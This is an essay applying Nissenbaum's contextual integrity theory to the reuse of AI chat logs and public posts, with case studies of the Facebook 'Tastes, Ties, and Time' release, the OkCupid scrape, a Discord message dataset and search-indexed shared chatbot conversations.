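# Contextual integrity and the reuse of AI chat logs: does public availability make it acceptable?

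## What contextual integrity is and how it tests a reuse of data

Contextual integrity is a theory of privacy that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum has developed since the late 1990s. In this theory, privacy is the appropriate flow of personal information, and a flow is appropriate when it fits the norms of the social setting the information came from. For example, a doctor who passes a patient's diagnosis to a specialist respects the patient's privacy, but would violate it by passing the same diagnosis to the patient's employer.

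The theory applies to the reuse of conversations with AI assistants such as ChatGPT. People tell these assistants about illnesses, debts, quarrels and work. The company that runs an assistant, its provider, stores each conversation as a chat log, and users can often create a shared link, a web address that shows one conversation to others. Researchers and AI developers collect chat logs from shared links, research services that record conversations, and providers' own servers. They use the logs to train AI systems, watch for misuse and test new models. Anyone with a browser can open some of these logs, and people who reuse them often treat that as sufficient permission.

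In a hypothetical case, a woman with a numb hand and weeks of tiredness describes her symptoms to an AI assistant, mentions that her mother has multiple sclerosis, and asks whether she should worry. She then sends her sister a shared link to the conversation. Months later, a stranger building a dataset of chatbot conversations comes across the page and copies it.

### The public-availability argument

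The stranger has a ready defence:

1. Anyone can reach the text.
2. What anyone can reach carries no privacy claim.
3. So anyone may reuse the text for any purpose.

Strictly, the conclusion also requires the premise that privacy is the only possible ground for objection, and copyright might be another. But the argument depends mainly on step 2.

Nissenbaum (1998), in *Protecting Privacy in an Information Age*, called an earlier version of this argument "knock-down" because philosophers, judges and businesses so often thought it ended the discussion. Its defenders said that the information was trivial, so even a modest competing interest outweighed the privacy interest, and that people who expose a fact in public cannot take it back. They reasoned that someone who walks downtown in a red sweater has let everyone know about the sweater, and that a rule against noticing, remembering or mentioning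 it would restrict everyone else intolerably.

Companies used this argument to defend commercial products. In 1990 Lotus, a software company, and Equifax, a credit bureau, announced a CD-ROM that would list the names, addresses, ages, incomes and buying habits of about 120 million people in the United States. They dropped the product in January 1991 after receiving an estimated 30,000 letters of protest. Executives continued to insist that it would not have violated anyone's privacy because it used only information in the public domain.

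A numb hand and a mother's multiple sclerosis are not trivial information in the way a red sweater is, so the claim of triviality fails in the symptoms case. The stranger can still argue that the user let the text out and that other people should be free to use what they find.

Nissenbaum answered that this argument relies on an ambiguity about what the person has agreed to. A supermarket shopper accepts that other shoppers will see the contents of her cart, but she has not agreed that a company may record the contents, sell the record and combine it with others to model her behaviour. Letting people see something is different from giving up control over it. Patent and copyright law already recognise this difference by letting inventors and authors publish their work without surrendering it. Nissenbaum granted that nobody can expect passers-by to look away. On this view, a stranger who opens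 the user's page by accident and reads it has done little wrong, but copying the page needs a defence.

Step 1 is also difficult because "anyone can reach it" covers very different situations. Before computers, a person who wanted a public court record had to travel to the courthouse and copy it out, and that effort limited exposure even though no rule did. Nissenbaum also borrowed an example from the computer scientist Larry Hunter, in which neighbours who glance out of their windows harm no one, but if they all write down what they see and pool their notes, they have detailed profiles of everybody on the street. The user's page is semi-public in this sense, because strangers can in practice reach it, though she shared it with one reader in mind.

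### Contexts, norms and the five parameters

The 1998 article introduced the phrase "contextual integrity" but did not work out a theory of contexts. Nissenbaum (2004), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, began to supply one. The article built on the political philosopher Michael Walzer's idea that social life divides into spheres, each with its own standards of just distribution, and it required both the gathering and the passing on of information to fit the context. Zimmer (2005), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)*, pointed out that norms govern what others may learn about a person even in public places, such as on a walk through a park. Nissenbaum (2010), in *Privacy in Context*, defined the right to privacy as a right to the appropriate flow of information about oneself, rather than a general right to control that information or to keep others from having it.

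*Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019) defines a context as a distinct domain of social life, such as health care, education or the family. A context consists of roles (physician, patient), characteristic activities and, most importantly, the purposes and values around which people organise the domain. A context is not a place. A conversation does not become medical because it happens in a hospital corridor, and by the same reasoning it does not become a public statement because it has a web address.

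An informational norm is a shared rule about which flows of information are appropriate in a context. Some norms are laws, but many are tacit, such as the understanding that people do not ask colleagues what they earn. A complete norm specifies five parameters, which the table applies to the invented case.

| Parameter | What it specifies | User to sister | Page to dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data subject | Whom the information is about | The user and her mother | The same |
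| Sender | Who passes it on | The user | The provider's website, then the stranger |
| Recipient | Who receives it | Her sister | The stranger, then anyone who obtains the dataset |
| Information type | What kind of information it is | Symptoms and a family illness | The same, plus whatever readers infer |
| Transmission principle | The condition under which it passes | The user's choice, in family confidence | Copying without notice or consent |

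The transmission principle is the least familiar of the five. Examples include consent, confidentiality, notice, sale and legal compulsion. Nissenbaum uses it to explain why a street camera differs from a passer-by, even if both see the same face. People on the street can see who is looking at them, but not who is watching through a camera. Similarly, the user knows her sister but will never learn that the stranger exists.

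All five parameters need a value. Nissenbaum cites studies in which people judged short descriptions of data practices. When a description left out a parameter, readers filled it in differently. The question "Is it acceptable to reuse shared chats?" can't be answered as it stands because it leaves parameters unspecified.

The information type can also change even if the text stays the same. Nissenbaum uses the metaphor of a "data food chain" to describe inference, in which analysts derive more revealing data from less revealing data. The retailer Target, for example, worked out which customers were pregnant from their purchases. A customer who accepts that a shop holds her purchase history has not thereby agreed to it knowing she is pregnant, and Nissenbaum argues that the norms for the raw data do not automatically extend to the conclusion. In the user's case, a numb hand, fatigue and an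 affected mother suggest a diagnosis that she never stated.

The five parameters do not include the recipient's purpose in using the information, a possible gap that matters a good deal for reuse. The computer scientist Anupam Datta has urged Nissenbaum to add a "use" parameter, and by 2019 she was increasingly persuaded. Without it, an evaluator has to include the purpose in another parameter, for instance as the transmission principle "for medical research only".

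### The two-stage test

In the first stage, the evaluator describes the old and new flows by their five parameters and looks for what changed. If the new flow departs from the settled norms of the context, the evaluator presumes that it violates privacy. PrivaCI's *Privacy in Context / Interactive Glossary*, an online guide to the theory, lists three possible results: conformance, breach, and lacuna, which means that no existing norm covers the flow. The evaluator stops if the result is conformance and otherwise goes on to the second stage.

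The copy in the dataset breaches old and fairly clear norms about sharing news of illness within a family. A sister may worry, give advice and perhaps tell her husband, but she may not give the account to strangers for their own projects. Copying the page into the dataset changes both the recipient and the transmission principle. If the sister herself had given the page to the dataset builder, few people would excuse her just because anyone could have opened the link.

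Nissenbaum starts from a presumption for the old norm because it usually reflects a compromise among many people's interests, reached over time. She acknowledges that critics may call this naive, since powerful people shape customs too. The presumption can be overturned in the second stage, when the evaluator asks whether the new flow is better, judged by the interests of the people it affects, ethical and political values, and the purposes of the context.

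The interests in the symptoms case are mixed. The user and her mother risk embarrassment, and an employer or insurer might draw conclusions about them. Researchers gain a realistic example of how people ask about neurological symptoms, and later users may get better answers from a model trained on it. The ethical values also conflict. The freedom to study what one finds supports the stranger, but the reuse is unfair to the user because she carries the risk, other people benefit and nobody asks her.

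So far this is ordinary balancing, and reasonable people could easily disagree about the result. Under the theory, the evaluator must also consider the purposes of the context. Nissenbaum's illustration is medical secrecy. Patients who fear that their records will reach the wrong people may lie to their physicians, move from doctor to doctor or stay away altogether, which harms their own health and sometimes other people's. The invented case is closely parallel. People describe symptoms and show the answer to a relative to decide whether to see a doctor and to have somebody look out for them. A user who expects strangers to collect her links may leave out her mother's illness, which could be the detail her sister most needs to give good advice.

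This consideration does not always favour the person the information describes. Nissenbaum accepts that doctors may sometimes give information to public health officials against a patient's wishes, so that officials can trace a contagious disease or a toxic chemical, because that flow serves the purpose of health care. If the stranger were a health officer looking for cases of poisoning, the same copy might be acceptable.

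For a general-purpose dataset, the presumption against reuse stands. Research does benefit, but that benefit hardly depends on taking this page without telling the woman who wrote it. The page could still enter a dataset under different conditions. Nissenbaum prefers to adjust a parameter where that is enough, by limiting the recipients, requiring some form of authorisation, or auditing what they do with the data.

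### Are there norms for chatbots yet?

ChatGPT appeared only in late 2022, so it is unclear which settled norms the stranger could have breached. Prégent (2025), in *Why you should not use CI to evaluate socially disruptive technology*, develops this worry most fully ("CI" is contextual integrity). When a new practice has no norms of its own, evaluators borrow some from a similar context. In her 2010 book, Nissenbaum compared web searches with research in a library and concluded that search companies should keep their users' queries as strictly confidential as a librarian would.

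Prégent objects that a norm has authority only in the context where it developed. The choice of comparison is also loosely constrained. The web also resembles newspapers, magazines and the Yellow Pages, where the norm is open access. An evaluator who started from those would have found that the search companies had not departed from the norm, and would never have reached the second stage. Some technologies also disrupt the values of a context along with its norms. Prégent's examples include civil aviation and the contraceptive pill. Prégent concludes that the theory works only in retrospect for such cases.

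Nissenbaum had already conceded in 2019 that the relevant old norm may be impossible to find. She argued that an evaluator can do without one by mapping the flow and then weighing it directly by interests, values and purposes. PrivaCI prescribes the same method when there is a gap in the norms. Nissenbaum added that rival accounts of privacy fare no better when norms are missing. Her answer seems good for an evaluator who admits the gap, but it does less to address Prégent's worry about an evaluator who fills the gap with a convenient comparison.

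How much the objection weakens the symptoms case depends on which flow is in question. The norms between the user and the assistant are unsettled, because the assistant is somewhat like a doctor and somewhat like a search engine, and the two comparisons suggest different rules. Surveys can help establish what users expect. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (Tran, Lu and colleagues, 2025), for example, surveyed 300 ChatGPT users in the United States. Between the user and her sister, little is new except the web address. Prégent accepts judging a new tool by the existing norms of the context it enters, and gives the example of a virtual assistant for doctors. A confidence shared between sisters by link seems to be the same sort of case.

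### The weight of custom

Critics call contextual integrity conservative, on two grounds, because it presumes in favour of existing norms. One is that the approach may miss morally relevant effects of a technology, as van de Poel argues in *Socially Disruptive Technologies, Contextual Integrity, and Conservatism About Moral Change* (2022). A system may deepen an old injustice without breaching any settled norm.

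The other complaint is that the theory allows privacy norms to erode. In *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, a 2025 article, Diamantis predicts that if judges adopted the theory as a legal rule, a company could loosen its practices a little at a time without ever making the abrupt departure that the first stage detects. Once people were used to each change, it would become the baseline for judging the next. Judicial errors would not cancel out either, because a company could return with a slightly different version of a practice that a court wrongly forbade, while people would adapt to one that a court wrongly permitted, and it would become custom.

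Nissenbaum saw part of this in 1998. If informational norms were only convention, complaints about a new practice would lose their force once people got used to it. So at least some norms have to protect something of independent value. She cited the philosopher James Rachels, who argued that people need to decide who knows what about them to have different relationships with different people. The user will still need to tell her sister something she would not tell a stranger, even when copying has become familiar.

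That reply applies only in the second stage, however, and an evaluator may never get there. If dataset builders kept copying shared links for years and every user came to know it, the copying would pass the first stage as conforming to established norms, and under PrivaCI's procedure the analysis would end. In a passage that Diamantis quotes, the 2010 book acknowledges that the framework appears to offer no buffer against insidious shifts that people come to accept as normal. The sensible fix is to weigh interests, values and purposes even where a flow matches current custom. Nissenbaum's 2019 version allows this, since the evaluation can proceed without an older practice for comparison.

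### Who draws the context

The choice of how to describe the context largely decides the case. Nissenbaum treats people who use Google as researchers in something like a public library. Diamantis replies that Google would rather describe them as consumers of its services, or as the product it offers to advertisers, and that advertisers and website owners would have their own descriptions. The library comparison may not help the user either. Diamantis had to hand over a driver's license to get a library card, so if Google is like a library, perhaps it may demand identification before a search. The second stage adds values such as freedom, efficiency and democracy without ranking them. Diamantis expects this vagueness to favour the side with more money for lawyers, which in privacy cases is usually the company.

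The stranger would say that the context is web publishing, because the user created a page that anyone can open, and people normally copy, index and quote web pages.

Nissenbaum's definition helps somewhat here because it ties a context to roles and purposes. The user was asking her sister for advice and used the link to send her the conversation, with no wider readership in mind. "Publishing" therefore describes the technology she used better than it describes what she was doing. If she had put the same conversation on a blog to warn others about a symptom, she would have been publishing it, and the stranger's case would be much stronger. The theory thus gives a reason to treat two equally accessible pages differently, which the public-availability argument cannot do. People who rely on that argument have also chosen a context, the open web, and assigned it a single permissive norm, but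 they seldom defend that choice.

Diamantis notes that a consent rule at least produces some clear violations, as when a firm never discloses a practice. Nissenbaum (2011), in *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online*, had criticized consent for assuming that people can understand every relevant fact when they agree. Diamantis does not claim that any rival theory would do better, and says that all of them may be worse. Diamantis's critique is persuasive as a prediction about court cases between unequal parties. It has less force against a moral assessment that states its choices openly. Such an assessment can guard against the problem by applying the test under each plausible description of the context and reporting where the results differ. For the symptoms page, the family description counts firmly against the copy. The case is closer under the publishing description, and the result would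 largely depend on what the dataset is for.

### Misapplication in language-model research

Computer scientists have taken up contextual integrity, but they often leave out its more difficult part. In *Position*, a paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning, Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025) welcomed the interest but argued that existing work on language models applies the theory inadequately. They set out four tenets of the theory, examined whether earlier studies deviated from them, and warned that such deviations can lead to wrong conclusions and flawed privacy designs.

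Nissenbaum's 2019 statement of the theory has four parts that can be used to assess studies: privacy is appropriate flow; appropriate flows conform to contextual norms; five parameters define a norm; and a norm's legitimacy depends on interests, values and contextual purposes. A study that only labels a chat log "public" or "sensitive" leaves out most of this. So does one that checks whether a model's judgements match majority opinion but not whether the majority's norm is a good one. Diamantis cites a 2017 review of computer-science papers using the theory, which had already found none that based its technical contribution on the normative part.

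Shvartzshnaider and Duddu also criticize how researchers run their experiments. Researchers often describe an information flow to a language model and ask whether it is acceptable. The model's answer can change with the wording of the question (prompt sensitivity) or the order of the answer options (positional bias). If a model approves of the stranger's copy when "acceptable" is listed first and rejects it when "acceptable" is listed last, its answers reflect the order of the options and are not evidence of the norms that govern sharing between sisters or copying by strangers.

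## Public posts and chat rooms collected for research and AI training

Academic researchers justified collecting social media data on the grounds that it was already public long before AI chat logs were available. The privacy scholar Michael Zimmer examined two well-known releases of such data, from Facebook in 2008 and the dating site OkCupid in 2016.

### Facebook profiles, 2008

In March 2006, a team from Harvard University and the University of California, Los Angeles, led by the sociologist Jason Kaufman, began downloading the Facebook profiles of an entire freshman class at one American college. *But the data is already public* (Zimmer, 2010) reconstructs how the project, called "Tastes, Ties, and Time", worked. Facebook and the college gave permission. Research assistants looked up each of the 1,640 students by hand and saved whatever they could see from their own accounts, and the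 college added its housing records. The team gathered students' ethnicity, home state, major, political views, sexual interests and friendships. It repeated the download every year until 2009. Its grant required it to share data, so it released the first year's profiles in September 2008.

Nobody asked the students for consent, but the team took precautions. It removed names, email addresses and phone numbers, kept the college's identity secret, and planned to withhold the list of students' cultural tastes until 2011. Other researchers had to sign terms that forbade them to identify anyone, and Harvard's ethics board approved the project.

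Zimmer worked out within days that the college was Harvard, without opening the dataset. The team had published a codebook, a guide to the variables that anyone could download. It gave the size of the class, and a public comment placed the college in New England, which left seven candidates. Only Harvard offered some of the majors listed in the codebook, such as Organismic and Evolutionary Biology.

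Zimmer did not try to identify individual students, but the codebook also showed that the class had exactly one student from each of Delaware, Louisiana, Mississippi, Montana and Wyoming. Once the college is known, a hometown newspaper story about a student leaving for Harvard could be enough to find that student's row and any political views and sexual interests listed in it. The team stopped approving requests for the data in October 2008, and the dataset was still offline in May 2010.

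Kaufman defended the project by asking whether someone who sits in a public square taking notes on passers-by would need their consent. He said the dataset contained "almost no information that isn't on Facebook". Zimmer replied that an observer in a square sees whoever happens to walk past and can only guess at their age or background. The Harvard team worked from a list of names and, year after year, saved what a whole class had written about itself.

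Zimmer's other reply is more damaging, because it challenges the claim that anyone could reach the data. Facebook let students show their profiles only to people in their own college network, and the research assistants belonged to that network. A student who had hidden her profile from everyone outside it could still have ended up in a public release. Zimmer could only infer that this had happened, but the team conceded in its codebook that "public" meant visible to the assistant who downloaded the data.

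Students originally shared their profiles with friends and classmates to socialise. The research team then sent the profiles to any researcher whose application it approved. In terms of contextual integrity, this changed the sender, the recipients and the transmission principle. The information type also changed, because the team had joined the profiles to housing records and was building a four-year history of each student.

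The research had some value. *Tastes, Ties, and Time*, a section of the textbook *Bit by Bit*, cites a 2012 article by team members on how social networks and behaviour evolve together. The team's use of the data is therefore easier to defend than its release, which exposed the students' information to many more people and relied on anonymisation that failed almost at once.

### OkCupid profiles, 2016

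Unlike the Harvard team, Emil Kirkegaard, a graduate student at Aarhus University in Denmark, did not try to hide who his subjects were. As Zimmer (2018) recounts, Kirkegaard created an OkCupid profile to get into the site and then ran a scraper, a program that copies web pages automatically, from November 2014 to March 2015. It collected the usernames, ages, locations and sexual orientations of nearly 70,000 people, along with their answers to the site's 2,600 most popular questions, which covered drug use, infidelity and sexual preferences. In May 2016 he posted all the data on the Open Science Framework, a website for sharing research. Zimmer found no sign that he had sought consent from OkCupid or its users, or approval from an ethics board.

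When someone on Twitter asked Kirkegaard whether he had anonymised the data, he answered, "No. Data is already public." The draft paper accompanying the dataset argued that the release merely put available data in a more useful form. He kept the usernames partly so that other researchers could go back and add heights, profile texts and photographs.

The description "already public" was only partly accurate. Vice's *70,000 OkCupid Users Just Had Their Data Published* called the profiles semi-public, because some could be found by searching for a username but visitors had to log in to see everything. Scott Weingart, a digital humanities specialist quoted in Fortune (2016), thought it would be easy to identify more than 10,000 of the people and link them to their sexual inclinations. His figure was an offhand, untested estimate, but the risk is clear because people often use the same username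 on several sites.

According to Retraction Watch's *Publicly available data on thousands of OkCupid users pulled over copyright claim* (2016), Kirkegaard said that the Open Science Framework removed the dataset after OkCupid filed a copyright complaint.

Zimmer applied contextual integrity to the case and concluded that the release was unjustifiable. OkCupid members answer intimate questions so that the site and other members can judge whether they would suit each other. Most people who read the answers are members with profiles of their own. Kirkegaard replaced this mutual exchange with a one-sided, unannounced download and opened the answers to everyone. Zimmer found no benefit to the users or to the site's purposes, and expected real damage to both. The conclusion seems right even if the research is more valuable than Zimmer thought, because most questions about how dating preferences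 vary in a population don't require usernames.

Ethics boards in the United States had little basis for stopping such projects. *OkCupid and the Ethics of Big Data Research*, Zimmer's article for the research-ethics association PRIMR, explains that the federal research rules define "private information" as information people reasonably expect nobody to record or make public. Many researchers infer that a post without access restrictions falls outside this definition.

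### What social media users expect

Zimmer inferred users' expectations from the way the sites worked, whereas Fiesler and Proferes (2018) asked users directly. In July 2016 they surveyed Twitter users through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online tasks, and analysed the answers of 268 people whose main account was public. Of these, 61.2% had not known that researchers sometimes study tweets, and 64.9% thought researchers should not be able to use tweets without the user's permission. But if a university researcher asked for permission, 53.4% said they would give it, 13.8% said they would refuse, and the rest said it would depend.

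Fiesler and Proferes also asked how people would feel if a study used one of their tweets under various conditions. The table combines "very" and "somewhat" answers and leaves out neutral ones.

| Condition | Uncomfortable | Comfortable |
|---|---|---|
| A computer analyses the tweet and no researcher reads it | 16.9% | 52.6% |
| The study covers millions of tweets | 21.3% | 53.2% |
| The study covers a few dozen tweets | 46.8% | 29.2% |
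| The researchers quote the tweet anonymously | 25.8% | 47.8% |
| The researchers quote it with the username | 55.9% | 22.4% |
| The user learns of the study afterwards | 50.4% | 29.1% |
| The user never learns of it | 66.8% | 16.8% |
| The tweet was public but the user had deleted it | 63.8% | 15.6% |

The share of people who were uncomfortable ranges from about one in six to two in three, even though every row describes a tweet that anyone could once read, so public availability alone doesn't explain their answers. Fiesler and Proferes found no significant relationship between people's comfort and their age, gender, education or how often they used Twitter. Their results therefore don't support the common idea that young or heavy users don't care.

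In a survey, Gilbert, Vitak and Shilton (2021) asked American Facebook users to judge short descriptions of research projects. The field of research, the type of content, the purpose and people's awareness of the collection all affected their judgements, and awareness mattered most. Awareness belongs to the transmission principle. Purpose has no parameter of its own in the standard theory, so its influence supports Anupam Datta's proposal to add one for use.

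Neither survey was about AI training, and their results are hard to extrapolate to it. A company that trains a language model on tweets processes millions of them by machine, and relatively few people were uncomfortable with either condition. But the company also usually takes tweets without telling anyone, and may keep posts that users have since deleted. Discomfort was also higher, at 48.5%, when Fiesler and Proferes asked about a person's entire Twitter history. People who take surveys for pay may also be more relaxed about research than other users. The surveys show that users distinguish between uses of public posts, but they can't be used to estimate what percentage would support or oppose AI training.

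### Discord, where members talk to one another

Tweets are addressed to anyone who reads them, whereas people on Discord, a chat platform, mostly talk to the other members of their "servers", which are group spaces divided into channels. Some servers are small groups of friends. Others are listed in a directory called Discovery, where anyone can find them, read their public messages and join.

Aquino, Bento and colleagues at the Federal University of Minas Gerais in Brazil published a dataset of 2.05 billion Discord messages by 4.74 million users in *Discord Unveiled* (2025). They searched Discovery, Discord's directory of public servers, for every combination of up to four letters and digits. This produced 31,673 servers, from which they randomly sampled 3,167. They then collected the messages through Discord's API, the interface programs use to request data from the platform. Discord lets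 new members read all past messages that haven't been deleted, and the API gives the same access, so the team was able to gather conversations going back to 2015 in a little over two weeks.

Aquino and colleagues replaced each username with a pseudonym and each user ID with a scrambled code, including IDs that appeared inside messages. They acknowledged that no such process can guarantee anonymity. Each person keeps the same pseudonym throughout the dataset, so a reader can put together everything that person wrote. The steps they describe also do not remove names, towns or schools that members typed into their messages. A member who mentioned her first name in 2019, her town in 2021 and her employer in 2023 might be quite easy to find. The conversations cover topics including mental health, politics and dating.

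Aquino and colleagues defended the collection by arguing that these servers are explicitly public under Discord's terms of use, which every user accepts. A Discord spokesperson disagreed, telling Gizmodo (*Researchers Dump 2 Billion Scraped Discord Messages Online*) that scraping without the company's written consent breaks those terms and that the company was investigating. Dissent's (2025) blog post *Researchers Scrape 2 Billion Discord Messages and Publish Them Online*, which quotes the news site 404 Media, reported "some panic" among moderators and users. Aquino and colleagues had submitted the paper to ICWSM, a conference on social media research, whose programme chairs asked for downloads to be suspended.

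The dispute over the terms matters more legally than it does for contextual integrity. Even if Discord had approved the scraping, members would still have been writing to each other under rules set by their own moderators. Aquino and colleagues recognise this when they explain why Discord is worth studying, describing its communication as "semi-private" in contrast to Twitter and Reddit. It is difficult to justify the research on that basis and then treat the messages as simply public when considering the ethics.

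The result depends partly on how one describes the context. If a Discovery server is a public forum, members can hardly expect confidentiality. Each server has at least 1,000 members and advertises for more, so a researcher who reads the messages and reports general patterns breaches little. If a server is more like a club open to anyone, members accept newcomers who can take part and whom moderators can remove, but they don't expect a stranger to copy every conversation. The open download is hard to defend under either description, because the copy survives when members or moderators delete a message on Discord, and nobody can moderate the people who hold it. Access limited to vetted researchers, with the text cleaned more thoroughly, would be much easier to defend.

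If public availability were enough to make reuse acceptable, this dataset and two far worse collections would also be equally acceptable. 404 Media's *Researchers Scrape 2 Billion Discord Messages and Publish Them Online* mentions Searchcord, a tool by an unrelated programmer that shows Discord chat histories without anonymisation. 404 Media's *A Spy Site Is Scraping Discord and Selling Users’ Messages* describes Spy Pet, a service that tracked individual users across servers, sold access for as little as $5, and offered its data for AI training.

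### The case for open collection

Aquino and colleagues give a serious reason for collecting at this scale. Twitter has severely limited its API, and Meta has tightened access to Facebook and Instagram data. This leaves outside researchers with fewer sources for studying how extremist groups exploit loose moderation or how misinformation spreads. If they may not collect public messages themselves, each platform decides who can study it. Collection has continued since. *TeraGram*, a 2026 dataset by Viola Priesemann and colleagues, contains more than 5.9 billion messages from public channels and groups on the messaging app Telegram.

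Researchers also cannot obtain consent from 4.74 million people, many of whom will have abandoned their accounts. Those who answered would be unrepresentative, and researchers studying harassment can expect harassers to decline. A strict consent rule would therefore end some research, including research that protects the people who use these platforms.

This argument is strong against requiring individual consent but weaker as an excuse for telling nobody. The Discord sample had 3,167 servers, and a team that can download two billion messages can probably write to each server's moderators. Moderators can't consent on behalf of their members, but they could post a notice and pass on requests for removal. Notice after the fact would help somewhat, judging by the Twitter survey, where it lowered discomfort from 66.8% to 50.4%. To reduce the burden of seeking consent, Hutton and Henderson, in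 *I Didn’t Sign Up for This!*, used contextual integrity to study whether norms about what people willingly share on social networks could spare participants some of the requests.

The case for independent research also does not transfer easily to AI training. A researcher studying moderation on Discord needs messages from Discord, whereas a developer who wants a chatbot to sound natural can use casual conversations that people agree to supply. Yet Aquino and colleagues list chatbots among the possible applications of their dataset, alongside research on political debate and mental health. Once a dataset is open to everyone, people may use it for purposes other than the public-interest research that justified its collection.

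### Language models and text meant for the public

Machine-learning researchers have had their own version of this dispute. Language models tend to memorise phrases from their training text, and an attacker can sometimes extract them. A model trained on chat rooms could therefore repeat a message to people who would never have found the server. Developers have two main defences. One is sanitisation, which means deleting names, phone numbers and similar details before training. The other is differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any single record can affect the trained model. In its basic form, a training method *M* is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets *D* and *D′* that differ in one record and any set *S* of possible results,

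Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*].

When ε is small, the model is much the same whether or not the record was in the data, so an observer learns little about that record.

Brown, Lee and colleagues (2022) argue in *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* that sanitisation and differential privacy make assumptions too narrow for natural language and for privacy as a social norm. If six members of a Discord server discuss a seventh member's pregnancy without using a name or a number, sanitisation may find nothing to delete. Differential privacy does no better if each message counts as one record, because removing any one message leaves the news in the others. A developer could treat the whole conversation as one record, but people repeat news in other conversations, so no fixed boundary will always contain it.

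Brown and colleagues conclude that developers should train language models on text that people explicitly produced for public use. This rule is based on the author's intended audience rather than on who can access the text, so it allows newspaper columns but excludes most Discord chat.

Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini (2022), in *Considerations for Differentially Private Learning with Large-Scale Public Pretraining*, question whether a model first trained on a huge collection of web text without privacy protection should count as privacy-preserving. Developers commonly train models this way because differential privacy usually makes them less accurate. They apply it only while adapting the model to a smaller, sensitive dataset, such as hospital notes. The guarantee covers the hospital's patients but not anyone whose words came from the web, because the method treats web text as public and therefore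 as having no privacy to lose. Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini warn that calling such a model "private" could cause harm and erode public trust in differential privacy. They also worry that the models that gain most from web text are too large for people to run on their own devices, so users have to send their private data to another company.

The shortcut builds step 2 of the public-availability argument into a technical definition. Someone who reads that a model is "differentially private" has no reason to suspect that the claim doesn't cover most of the people whose writing was used to train the model.

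The rule that Brown and colleagues propose is the better starting point, but it is hard to apply. A developer who collects billions of web pages has no record of their authors' intentions and has to guess from the type of site. Twitter users themselves disagree about the use of public posts. One of Fiesler and Proferes's respondents said that anyone who didn't want people to know something shouldn't post it, while others saw their tweets as property that researchers had no right to take. The rule also considers only the author's intentions, so it would allow a developer to use a blog post that a man wrote for the public about his ex-wife's drinking, even though this could harm her.

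## Shared chatbot links collected from the web

People who post on Twitter or in a listed Discord server can expect strangers to read their posts. The public can normally read a conversation with an AI assistant only if the user shares it. Whether researchers may collect these conversations therefore depends a good deal on what users were trying to do when they shared them.

### Sharing a link and publishing a page

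ChatGPT's share button creates a web page with a snapshot of the conversation. The page's address includes a string of characters too long to guess, but anyone who has the address can open the page or forward the link. The snapshot normally includes everything said before the link was created, so a user who wants to show a friend the last answer may also show every question that led to it.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Shared Links FAQ* (2023) described the links as a way to send conversations to friends, colleagues and collaborators in place of screenshots. It warned that anyone with a link could view the conversation and forward the link, and it advised users to leave out sensitive content. But it also said that the links were "intended for direct sharing between individuals" and that search engines did not index them, so users had reason to expect that strangers would not find their conversations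 by searching.

OpenAI changed that assurance in April 2025. Windows Central's *ChatGPT chats won't show up on Google anymore* compares archived copies of the help page. The page still had the old wording on 26 April. Two days later, OpenAI told users that shared links stayed out of search results by default, but that they could choose to have a link indexed.

*The ChatGPT sharing dialog demonstrates how difficult it is to design privacy* (Willison, 2025) reproduces the checkbox that users ticked to make shared chats searchable. After a user created a link, a window titled "Public link created" showed an unticked box labelled "Make this chat discoverable", with the note "Allows it to be shown in web searches". Anyone who had the link could open the chat, and ticking the box also let people find it through Google. In terms of contextual integrity, users who only create a link still choose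 the first recipients, but they give up that choice if they knowingly tick the box.

Providers can also limit who can open a shared link. According to OpenAI's *Sharing conversations and scheduled tasks in ChatGPT*, only members of the same workspace can open a link made in a business or university account. Links from personal accounts have no such limit, and users can't choose who may open them or set an expiry date. Duck.ai links expire after 30 days, according to DuckDuckGo's *Sharing Chats in Duck.ai*.

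### The search-indexing episodes

In July 2025, Fast Company's *Google could be reading your ChatGPT conversations. Concerned?* reported nearly 4,500 shared ChatGPT conversations in Google results. Anyone could find them by searching for the part of the web address that all shared links have in common. Many contained nothing personal, but in others people wrote about addiction, physical abuse and serious mental illness. One user described their sex life, their family history and their unhappiness in a foreign country, and asked for help with post-traumatic stress. ChatGPT did not show users' names, but some users had typed in names, locations and circumstances that could identify them.

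The 4,500 conversations were a small part of the total. 404 Media's *Nearly 100,000 ChatGPT Conversations Were Searchable on Google* describes a researcher's much larger collection, which included what appeared to be non-disclosure agreements, discussions of confidential contracts and many requests to write LinkedIn posts.

According to Morris (2025), *OpenAI will no longer let ChatGPT conversations be discoverable on Google*, OpenAI at first called the checkbox label "sufficiently clear". It withdrew the option to make conversations discoverable on 31 July. Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, said the company had meant to help people discover useful conversations but had given them too many opportunities to share things by accident.

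Willison thinks the confusion was warranted, though some commentators were baffled that anyone could misread such a plain option. "Discoverable" is jargon, and users had to know that "web searches" meant Google and not a search box inside ChatGPT. Many people also click through any window that interrupts them. Willison adds that hardly anyone who sends a chat to a friend also wants it in Google, so a user could reasonably conclude that the box meant something else. People interpreted the option by the ordinary purpose of sharing, much as Nissenbaum's theory would predict.

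The share button in Grok, the assistant made by Elon Musk's company xAI, created a page that search engines could index, with no checkbox for users to opt in and no warning. Nolan (2025), in *Thousands of private user conversations with Elon Musk’s Grok AI chatbot*, reports that search engines had indexed more than 370,000 Grok chats, including medical and psychological questions, business details and at least one password. Forbes, which broke the story, contacted two of the users, and neither had known that their chats were public. The number of indexed Grok chats is therefore very poor evidence of how many people wanted to publish one.

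Meta's AI app instead had a public feed, called Discover, where users could post conversations. When Willison looked in August 2025, the app offered a choice between "Post to feed", where anyone could see the conversation, and a link for "specific people". He praised the wording but noted that Meta might have updated it recently. People had already posted humiliating secrets to the feed, apparently without realising it was public, and Nolan adds that posts there also appeared on Google. A user who understood the button had published the conversation in the full sense, but a post is only moderate evidence that its author understood, even in an app with a visible public feed.

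Shared chatbot content was still appearing in search results in July 2026, when Axios' *Users' Claude creations are showing up in Google search* (2026) found documents and small apps made with Anthropic's assistant Claude, including business plans and planning documents for a clinical trial. Anthropic replied that its links are unguessable and that search engines find them only after someone posts them where search engines can see them. The company added that people who share a conversation make it publicly accessible, and that third parties may archive it "like other public web content".

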